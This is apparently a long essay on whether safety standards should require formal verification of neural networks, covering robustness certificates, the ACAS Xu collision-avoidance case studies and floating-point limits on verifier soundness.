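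The last argument is that standards should require verification because today's tools are immature, and a requirement would encourage people to improve them. If every maker of a safety-critical product had to supply proofs, companies could sell verifiers to all of them, universities could train people to use the tools, and the industry would have a reason to agree on common file formats. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with medicine, where drug companies invest heavily in clinical trials because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not let them sell a drug without evidence of safety. They expect similar rules to produce similar investment in AI safety.

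Dalrymple and colleagues add that verification might cost much less per product over time. Companies have to pay for thorough testing again with each new system, but they could reuse good specifications and efficient verifiers once researchers have developed them.

Aviation shows that regulation can bring formal methods into industrial use. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis report in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice A Travel Guide* that aviation standards accept formal methods as part of mandatory certification, and that engineers have used the tools Astrée and Frama-C to analyse parts of several aircraft's code. But these standards allow manufacturers to use proofs without requiring them to, so the example supports giving credit for formal verification at least as much as it supports requiring it. The British defence standard that made formal methods compulsory in the 1990s is a closer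 precedent for a requirement.

Public funding can also pay for tools without a mandate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to develop safety standards for transformative AI, including a shared language for world models and specifications and a platform that checks proof certificates. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. In a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), a programme director said the agency had abandoned the selection process for one part of the programme and would extend its tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Since May 2026, ARIA has concentrated on these broader tools and on cybersecurity. Its work may therefore do more for the verification of conventional software than for proofs about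 neural networks.

In a reply to the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro concedes that industry does not yet use formal methods widely, which may be a sign of serious obstacles. He argues that the past is a poor guide because attackers will become much more powerful over the next decade and AI systems will become much better at mathematics. A mandate could speed up progress by creating steady demand, which can pay for engineers, training and computing power. It would do much less if the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to specify safe behaviour.

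## The case against requiring it

People can value formal verification and still oppose requiring every manufacturer to do it. An objection to a mandate gives a standards committee a reason not to insist on proofs, even if many engineers would do well to use them. It need not give an engineer who is free to choose how to gather evidence about a network a reason to leave proofs out, as an objection to verification itself would.

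The best-known critics of formal verification mostly like it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, begins his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by saying he is "not against formal verification". He objects that many papers claim too much for it. Andrew Dickson, who published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in August 2024, expects proofs to help make driverless cars and drones safer. Cullen and colleagues want more and better research on robustness certificates, which guarantee local robustness. None of these critics discusses whether a safety standard should require proofs, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a mandate.

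### Choosing a property because it is provable

Researchers have concentrated on local robustness partly because they can define it formally. They would like to prove that a network gives the same answer to any two inputs that mean the same thing to a person, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) say in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that nobody can formalise that kind of similarity. Researchers use the distance between inputs as a substitute.

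Local robustness is a poor match for what real attackers do. Mangal and colleagues defend it as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, but they acknowledge that it is too weak, because real attackers don't have to stay within a set distance of the original input, and also too strong, because few attackers can adjust every pixel at will. They also say that whether a robust network makes the larger system around it safe is relatively unexplored.

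Even for this narrow property, the result depends on which inputs the manufacturer checks. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that local robustness always fails somewhere if a classifier gives at least two different answers. The classifier has to switch between them somewhere, and inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. In one of the paper's examples, someone who checked only the training data would declare the classifier robust up to a distance of about 0.0054, but at another input, x₁ = 0.69459459, it is not robust at any distance. This needn't be a fault, since real categories have borders too. A standard therefore cannot demand local robustness everywhere, and a manufacturer who may choose the test points has a lot of control over the outcome.

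Some provable properties are broader. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe covers nine control tasks. The verifier has to prove, across a bounded space of states, that every state the network marks as safe obeys the safety constraint and that a system starting in one of these states stays among them. These properties are much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. However, each system's state consists of only two to six numbers, far fewer than a camera image contains.

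Supporters can also reply that other evidence is narrow. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares verifiers with classifiers that estimate whether a system is safe. A verifier's guarantee holds only on a defined operating domain, but a classifier's statistical guarantee holds only for the distribution its training data came from, and engineers have to retrain the classifier if conditions change. This is a good answer to the claim that narrowness makes proofs worthless, but a weaker defence of a mandate, because a mandate would make one narrow kind of evidence compulsory and leave the manufacturer to decide about the rest.

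### What a certificate leaves out

According to Cullen and colleagues, a robustness certificate is a distance within which a network's answer does not change, even if that answer is already wrong. Developers often describe it instead as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The paper's Theorem 1 states that a certificate of size ε at an input x can accompany either a correct or an incorrect classification, so the certificate's existence gives no information about whether someone has tampered with x.

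This follows from the definition of local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for all nearby inputs, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that a network reads it as a speed limit sign. If the network gives the same wrong answer for every image within a distance of 0.5, a verifier can correctly certify the altered photograph as robust at 0.5. The certificate then means that the image would have to change by at least 0.5 before the network could recognise the stop sign again.

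Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a constant classifier, which returns its one class with an expected score of 0.75. With noise of spread σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing would certify it to a distance of about 0.34 at every possible input, including images that show nothing. They allow that tampered inputs may tend to get smaller certificates, because such inputs often lie near a boundary between classes, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. In their view, users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

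Theorem 1 weakens the case for certificates issued during operation more than the case for proofs completed before a product is sold. Before sale, testers can use labeled images to report certified accuracy, which gives no credit for misclassified inputs. This isn't possible in operation, where nobody knows the true label of the next image. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10%. A standard could avoid this part of the problem by requiring certified accuracy instead of certificates alone.

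A second theorem in the paper concerns attackers who measure distance differently from the verifier. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes every number by the same amount, a certificate for a Euclidean distance of 1.0 covers changes only up to 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. That is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who shifts every value by one step is outside the guarantee, although the attack may still fail.

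Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. A certificate marks out a region that contains no class-changing input, so an attacker who sees it can skip that region and search beyond its edge. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This advice is hard to reconcile with one of the main arguments for a mandate, that outsiders could check the evidence themselves. A regulator could receive certificates in confidence, but publishing them would carry a risk. Secrecy would offer less protection for a network whose weights are public, since an attacker could compute the certificates.

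Their broader worry is "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without protecting much. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may neglect other defences and stop improving the model. They note that critics of differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published data reveal about individuals, similarly fear that companies will use its guarantee as advertising. They accept that a certificate can add some security without providing complete security, but they expect security theater as long as developers present certificates as guarantees. This is a prediction about behaviour, and the paper calls for studies of users' expectations but does not report one.

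Advocates can also use the word "guarantee" too broadly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that supports formal verification, promises guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". A few lines later it acknowledges that verification cannot eliminate all risks. The guarantees it describes cover specific properties, such as which files a process may read, and it argues reasonably that securing those parts would still leave an attacker with fewer openings. A buyer who read only the promise would expect much more. A British dispute over VIPER, a microprocessor sold as formally verified, was about a similar gap between what the claim suggested and what had been verified.

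Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not "(Yet)" imply security, as their paper's full title puts it, and they describe the paper as a call to arms for researchers. They ask for comparisons of computing cost that include randomized smoothing, which the yearly verification competition leaves out. They also want test data that resemble real uses, explanations of what a certificate of a given size means for a given task, and open code that others can audit. If researchers delivered all this, much of the paper's case against relying on certificates would weaken, but for now that case gives a standards committee a reason to wait before requiring verification.

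### Proofs about models and harm in the world

Dickson's objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* extends beyond robustness certificates. He argues that a proof can establish facts about a system of symbols, such as a program, but cannot give strong guarantees about events in the physical world. To prove that a machine will not hurt anyone, engineers need an accurate model of its surroundings and enough data to set the model's starting conditions. He thinks they cannot get either for most serious threats from AI.

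One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, removing every software fault would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, which would be a large gain for an expensive mission but far from a guarantee of success.

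Safety is harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro described AI systems that would not synthesise biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The data needed to simulate a whole body are also missing. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one human brain. Dickson adds that even a valid proof about a machine does not show that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, and that checking this would take intensive physical inspection.

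Omohundro replied in the essay's comments that engineers build bridges that stand for centuries without simulating every atom, because they follow design rules and know when those rules apply. A proof checker, he said, could confirm that a new bridge follows them. On DNA, he said that a synthesis machine would make only sequences a safety body had approved, and that the proof would cover the machine's lock. He said he had never proposed predicting which sequences are harmful. Verifying the lock is far more manageable than making such predictions, though the phrase "provably safe for humans" had suggested Dickson's reading.

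Another commenter, unconvinced by the comparison with bridges, argued that design rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. A milder form of this weakness would let a manufacturer with no bad intentions meet a mandate by proving the easiest property the mandate accepts.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, gives the most detailed defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, engineers could reject any virus design with a protein that might let the virus enter a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies,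 and Ammann concedes that her wider plan for protection against dangerous biology is too hard for current capabilities. If the world model is still wrong, she relies on the proposal's monitors and backup systems. To ensure that the proof matches the machine, she suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which asks for a proven limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson replied that for the gravest threats only a limit very close to zero would be of interest, since even a 1% chance that a machine makes a bioweapon is unacceptable. He also suspected that proving a weak limit would take almost as much modelling as proving a strong one. Martinez Suñe is right about what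 the proposal says, but nobody in the exchange could point to a working system that showed whether useful limits are achievable. A critic who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape called it "vaporware" and said monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Others answered that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects were testing it.

Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. She says that guaranteed safe AI does not try to make guarantees about such models, but would check their proposed actions against a formal model of the world. This concession matters more for a mandate on neural networks than the rest of the debate, because her defence could succeed completely without justifying a rule that every manufacturer must verify the network itself.

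A committee could avoid Dickson's objection by requiring proofs only of properties of the network as a mathematical function, such as local robustness, which can be proved without a theory of physics or biology. But the purpose of the proof is to prevent accidents in the physical world, so the committee would need separate evidence that the chosen property makes them less likely.

### What changes when proof is compulsory

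An engineer who uses a verifier voluntarily can choose properties that relate to the product's real dangers and stop when further proofs would reveal nothing new. Under a mandate, the engineer has to produce whatever the assessor accepts. Cullen and colleagues observe that in smaller organisations, just recording certificates may be enough to satisfy an audit. If so, companies could spend a good deal on compliance without reducing much risk. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to work on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He thinks that a proof based on a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality.

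A discussion of the bridge collapse in Baltimore illustrates the concern about money. Omohundro had cited the collapse, which followed a loss of power on a container ship, as a case for provably safe design. A commenter answered that safety also requires managers to keep the safety features, the shipyard to follow the design, the operator to maintain the ship, and nothing unforeseen to happen. Proof helps mostly with the design, and the commenter doubted that the design was at fault. Similarly, a proof about a car's neural network doesn't prevent failures caused by a dirty camera or a badly fitted brake. Proofs can still be worthwhile, but their value depends on how much of a product's risk comes from the faults they can exclude.

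A mandate could also lead manufacturers to use worse networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verifiers still have difficulty with networks of more than a few million neurons, and Cullen and colleagues note that exact methods restrict how developers design and train networks. Suppose a small pedestrian detector misses three people in 1,000 and has proofs of local robustness, while a larger one misses one in 1,000 but is too large to verify. A rule that accepted only the smaller detector would triple the number of missed pedestrians, unless attacks or unusual inputs would cause the larger one to miss many more.

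Supporters have two replies. Mangal and colleagues argue that a network can in theory be accurate, robust and efficient to certify without any trade-off, provided that inputs with different labels are far enough apart. This shows that such a network can exist, but not how to train one for every task. Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems they can verify, and that nobody needs a method for verifying arbitrary software. On this view, one purpose of the rule is to steer manufacturers away from networks that are hard to verify. Whether that is wise depends on how much performance manufacturers would give up, which will vary by product.

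Omohundro also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, writing that developers who cannot put provable bounds on a system's safety have "no business exposing the public to that system". He believes that makers of self-driving vehicles will need to supply safety analyses that a machine can check. Opponents can accept that manufacturers must justify their products and still reject proof as the only acceptable justification. Dickson expects better driverless cars to prevent thousands of deaths a year without any proof that they will never crash. If he is right, a rule that kept them off the road until such a proof existed would lead to deaths that the cars could have prevented. A rule that required only a proof of local robustness would cause less delay, but its supporters would have to show that this proof prevents enough accidents to justify the requirement.

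## Does a proved property make a system safer?

A proof can help prevent accidents only if the property it establishes is related to how accidents happen. Researchers have examined this link most closely for a set of neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They have proved properties of these networks since 2017, and some later checked whether an aircraft that follows the advice stays clear of other aircraft.

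### Forty-five networks for one aircraft

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Its designers computed a score for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for the certified computers that aircraft carry. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce an early prototype of the table in less than 3 megabytes.

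Katz and colleagues describe 45 of these networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, which engineers call the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Every second, it runs one network, which it picks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

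These collision avoidance networks are a research prototype. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the ACAS X family stores its decision logic in tables, so faults in the networks are not evidence of faults in the fielded system.

### Ten properties of a single decision

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to satisfy. The third, φ₃, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In this situation the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

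1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the scores must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. The intruder is therefore within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and a ψ close to π means that the two aircraft are facing each other. The lowest score is best, so the output condition means that at least one turn ranks above "clear of conflict".

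The verifier Reluplex gave these results in 2017:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁: for a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| φ₂: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| φ₃: no "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on | 42 | Proved for all |
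| φ₄: no "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is straight ahead and flying away | 42 | Proved for all |
| φ₅, φ₆, φ₉, φ₁₀: the expected advisory in one region of inputs | 1 each | All proved |
| φ₇: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| φ₈: with large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The two violations had different causes. For φ₈, the counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Engineers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. For φ₂, the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. An engineer therefore has to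 work out whether a counterexample reveals a fault in the network or a badly chosen property.

Verifiers can now check these properties quickly. The φ₁ proofs took about four and a half days of computing in 2017. In the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, verifiers had about two minutes per check to test φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Three tools settled all 186 checks, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

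Many of the 47 violations are weak evidence of danger. Judging by the order of the published results, 39 are violations of φ₂, and three are violations of φ₃ by the three networks that Katz and colleagues excluded when they checked that property. Those networks handle encounters in which the aircraft are about a minute or more from reaching the same altitude, so "clear of conflict" may be a sensible answer.

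### A turn that comes too late

All ten are *open-loop properties*, meaning that each concerns a single run of the network and does not cover what the aircraft does next. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks", because they ought to hold but do not guarantee safety over time.

φ₃ shows how wide this gap can be. Two aircraft that meet head-on at the speeds in φ₃ approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 30 feet in that time. A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If the aircraft in φ₃ are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

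φ₃ is still worth checking, since a network that detected no conflict at such close range might also be wrong at longer range. But the proof doesn't show that the network gives its advice early enough to help.

A *closed-loop property* describes how a network and the physical system it controls behave together over time. For ACAS Xu, the natural property to prove is that no encounter starting outside the system's range ends in a near mid-air collision. To prove it, engineers must combine the network with equations for the motion of both aircraft and follow their interaction through dozens of successive advisories.

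### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove this closed-loop property. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. A real system has to cope with harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

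Their method, *backreachability*, starts from the collisions and works back in time:

1. **Round the inputs.** Before each run of a network, the system rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid. In the first attempt, the grid steps were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network can then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so a computer can run it on each one that matters.
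2. **List the collisions.** Bak and Tran divided all near mid-air collisions into boxes: 4 for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory, and 2 for whether the altitude gap was closing. Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 boxes.
3. **Go back one second.** For each box, the program computes all the states from which the aircraft could have arrived there under the advisory in force. The motion under one advisory follows a linear equation, dx/dt = Ax, so the state one second earlier is exactly e^(−A)x.
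4. **Run the networks.** The program keeps only those earlier states in which a network would really have issued that advisory, and discards the others.
5. **Repeat.** The program goes back another second from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that box. If a state lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a complete path from a safe distance to a collision.
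6. **Replay the path without rounding.** If the original networks also let the aircraft collide, the path is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

Going backwards saves work because few possible encounters end in a collision. The method also doesn't analyse the inside of a network, so it works for networks of any size or design, provided they have few inputs. With a camera image as input, the grid would need far too many points.

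The attempted proof failed quickly. Usually within a minute of computing, the program found near mid-air collisions that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away |
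| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept ordering right turns in the last few seconds, and the aircraft came just inside the 500-foot limit |
| 111 | 390 | The system switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision |

The second encounter is the most troubling because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. Engineers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without them in many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

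Bak and Tran suspect that the problem in the fourth encounter came from how the network represents direction. The angles −180 and 180 degrees both point straight behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. When the intruder crossed behind the aircraft, the input jumped from one end to the other and the advisory changed sides. None of the ten open-loop properties had exposed this fault.

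Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for a fast aircraft. They succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but the system was unsafe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The successful proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

This proof has limits. It holds for the version of the system that rounds its inputs, and Bak and Tran point out that the original version could still be unsafe. They also check the distance between the aircraft only once a second, and at these speeds two aircraft can come up to 2,400 feet closer between checks. They say known techniques could extend the analysis to those intervals. Finally, 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, which few unmanned aircraft reach.

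A full check of the networks without rounding is harder still. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, believed that the tools of the time could not do it, even for an intruder that flew straight. They proposed a series of easier problems as steps towards it. They also noted that no advisory system can guarantee safety against an intruder that is faster than the aircraft and deliberately steers towards it. Any closed-loop proof of safety therefore has to assume limits on what the intruder does.

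### What simulation missed

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would find these collisions. For each of two situations, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the same number of encounters as in an earlier evaluation of the networks. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, the average was 0.07. At that rate, a tester who ran a single batch would have about a 93% chance of finding none.

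Simulation was enough to show that the system was unsafe in level flight, but it was misleading about which encounters were dangerous. In 150 million level-flight simulations, every unsafe encounter had an intruder flying at 927 feet per second (over 630 miles per hour) or more, so a tester might have concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous. But backreachability found a collision between an intruder flying at 390 feet per second (about 266 miles per hour) and an aircraft flying at about 76 miles per hour, which are ordinary speeds for a small aeroplane and a drone.

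Bak and Tran drew speeds and positions evenly from the whole permitted range in these simulations, so their results do not show how often such collisions would happen in real airspace. An earlier study with more realistic encounters, including sensor errors, had put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but it could not show whether the system or the sensor errors were the cause. Bak and Tran simulated perfect sensors, so they could rule out sensor errors as the cause of the collisions they found.

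Opponents of a requirement can point out that, in this case, a manufacturer could have submitted dozens of valid proofs for a system that steers aircraft into collisions. Supporters can answer that formal analysis uncovered dangers that 150 million simulations had missed, once researchers applied it to the right property. Together, these arguments suggest that requiring proofs of "properties" would achieve much less than requiring an analysis of the hazard itself.

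### Proofs that changed a design

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved closed-loop safety for similar but simpler networks. They divided the space of encounters into small cells and used a verifier to determine which advisories a network could give in each cell. They then worked forwards in time, assuming that the network could give any of those advisories anywhere in the cell and computing where the aircraft could be a second later. If this pessimistic version never reaches a collision, the real system can't either. But a collision in the pessimistic version doesn't prove that the real system is unsafe, because it may result from the approximation.

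For networks that give turning advice, the researchers fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and assumed exact turns and a straight-flying intruder. They proved that under these conditions the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. When they allowed slightly inexact turns, the proof failed. They then changed the training to make the system give advice more readily. The new networks passed with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second, but gave more frequent alerts. The researchers could not prove safety when the position measurements might be off by 5%, because the networks might then keep switching between left and right turn advice.

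The networks that give climbing and descending advice had a similar weakness. If the pilot took up to three seconds to respond, the system could reverse its advice while the pilot was still following the previous instruction. The researchers added a rule that prevents a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded. The analysis led directly to a better design, as supporters of verification hope it will. It also showed which assumptions the guarantee depended on, such as how precisely the aircraft turns.

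Researchers can also connect the two kinds of property. They first prove that an aircraft will stay safe indefinitely as long as each action comes from a permitted set, which depends on the current situation. A verifier then only has to check that the network always chooses from that set, which is a question about a single run. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for vertical collision avoidance, using a set that earlier researchers had proved safe. The open-loop proof then matters for safety because someone derived the property from the hazard, which no one had done for the ten properties of 2017.

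### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

In collision avoidance, an engineer can translate "straight ahead" into a range of angles, but for a neural network that processes camera images, no simple range of pixel brightness corresponds to a pedestrian.

To state the property "whenever there is a pedestrian in the picture, the network reports one" mathematically, someone would have to define the set of all images that show a pedestrian, including images of people in wheelchairs, people half hidden by parked cars and people carrying umbrellas at night. A program that could decide whether any image belongs to that set would already do the network's job.

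Researchers therefore use local robustness as a stand-in. A person supplies the correct label for one image, and the proof shows that the network gives the same label to all images close to it. Without the correct label, the proof might instead cover a wrong answer that the network gives to all those images, as Cullen and colleagues showed.

The range of inputs that a proof covers can be extremely small. In the 2026 competition, one set of problems, MetaRoom, tests networks that help indoor robots recognise 20 kinds of object. The tools try to prove that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation as examples of these movements. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples for six.

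A proof that allows the camera to move 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) in either direction covers 0.02 millimetres of its path. An engineer would need about 50,000 such proofs to cover one metre of travel towards one object, and a new set for a different object or different lighting. The six counterexamples are also hard to interpret. The verifier lets each pixel vary separately between its darkest and brightest value during the movement, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

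Results on other perception tasks vary widely. For traffic signs, the competition used three networks with accuracies of up to 96% on German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and the best tool found counterexamples for 36. For a small version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture, the best tool proved 66 of 72 properties. But these properties are weak. The network proposes 845 boxes for each picture, and a property holds if at least one of them still identifies the same object with enough confidence. It doesn't rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there.

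Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network. For a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers trained a network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined this network to the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers can again state properties in physical terms. In the competition, tools proved 59 of the 60 properties of this system and disproved the other.

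Using an image generator in place of the camera makes closed-loop analysis possible for some camera-based systems, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce a wet taxiway or a stray vehicle, the proof does not cover those situations. How well the generated images match real ones has to be tested, because nobody has a mathematical description of everything a camera might see.

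### How much risk a proof removes

A simple sum helps to compare these cases. Let R be the risk of harm from a product. Suppose that a property, if true, rules out a share s of that risk, and that the verdict "proved" is wrong with probability e, for instance because of a bug in the verifier. If the verdict is right, the remaining risk is R(1 − s). If it is wrong, assume that the proof has achieved nothing and the risk is still R. On average, the remaining risk is

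(1 − e) × R(1 − s) + e × R = R × (1 − s(1 − e)),

so the risk falls by a share of about s(1 − e). The figures below are invented to show how the two quantities interact:

| Share of risk the property rules out (s) | Chance that the verdict is wrong (e) | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 28.5% |
| 30% | 0.1% | about 30% |
| 2% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Making the verdict fifty times more reliable adds 1.5 percentage points in the first pair and 0.1 in the second. Choosing a property that covers 30% of the risk instead of 2% adds far more. Unless verifiers are very unreliable, the benefit of a proof depends mainly on how much of the risk the property covers.

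For perception networks, s is often small because it is a product of several shares. Suppose that errors by the pedestrian detector cause 20% of a car's serious accidents, and that small changes in pixel brightness cause 5% of those errors. Even a proof of robustness to such changes for every image the car's cameras will ever capture would prevent only 1% of the accidents. Deliberate attacks could make the share much larger, so the same proof is more useful for a network that faces attackers.

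The sum also assumes that the product would otherwise have had the fault. A proof does not change the network, so if the network already satisfied the property, the proof gives engineers better grounds for confidence but does not reduce accidents. Risk falls when a failed proof leads someone to repair the network, restrict its use or keep it off the market. Even then, attempting the proof adds no safety benefit if ordinary tests would have exposed the same fault.

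By this measure, the proof of φ₃ removed almost no risk, because it covers encounters in which any turn comes too late. The closed-loop proof for very fast aircraft would remove little risk, because few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The failed attempt to prove safety for all speeds was potentially worth the most, because it revealed specific collisions for engineers to fix. They could retrain the networks or add a safety net, a stored table that takes over from the network for certain inputs, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes. Under a standard that counted only successful proofs, a manufacturer would get credit for proving φ₃ but none for finding those collisions.

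## Can the proofs be trusted?

Even when engineers have chosen the right property, the network in the product may lack it despite a reported proof. The verifier may contain a bug. It may ignore the rounding in computer arithmetic. Engineers may also have converted the model to another format, compressed it or moved it to a different chip, so that the product doesn't run exactly what the verifier analysed. The last two problems overlap, since the chip and its software also determine how numbers are rounded.

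### Why the order of a sum matters

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest.

Rounding can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its terms. Working from left to right, a computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate 1000 + 1 − 1000 as 0, because it rounds 1001 to 1000, but it would calculate 1000 − 1000 + 1 as 1. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens with larger numbers. In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In the 32-bit format, this starts at 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

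A single neuron may add up thousands of products. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) divides the sum among many units that work in parallel, then combines their partial sums. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the network processes at once, and it can change from one run to the next. The same network file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines.

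In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that attackers could exploit floating-point error to find inputs that broke robustness claims a verifier had "proved". In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused verifiers to give wrong results by triggering numerical errors in their optimisation software.

Many verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this is not enough. The resulting bounds are correct for the ideal network, which computes without rounding, but the output of the running network can still fall outside them.

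The three-digit computer shows how. Suppose a neuron adds ten ones, the number 1000 and the number −1000, so that the true sum is 10:

| Order of addition | Result on the computer | Bounds from a careful verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The ten ones, then 1000, then −1000 | 10 | [10, 10] |
| 1000, then the ten ones, then −1000 | 0 | [0, 100] |

In the first order, no step needs rounding, so the verifier concludes that the neuron always outputs exactly 10. This is true of the ideal network, but a chip that starts with 1000 loses each of the ones to rounding and outputs 0. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would make the same mistake, because it too would be analyzing the ideal network.

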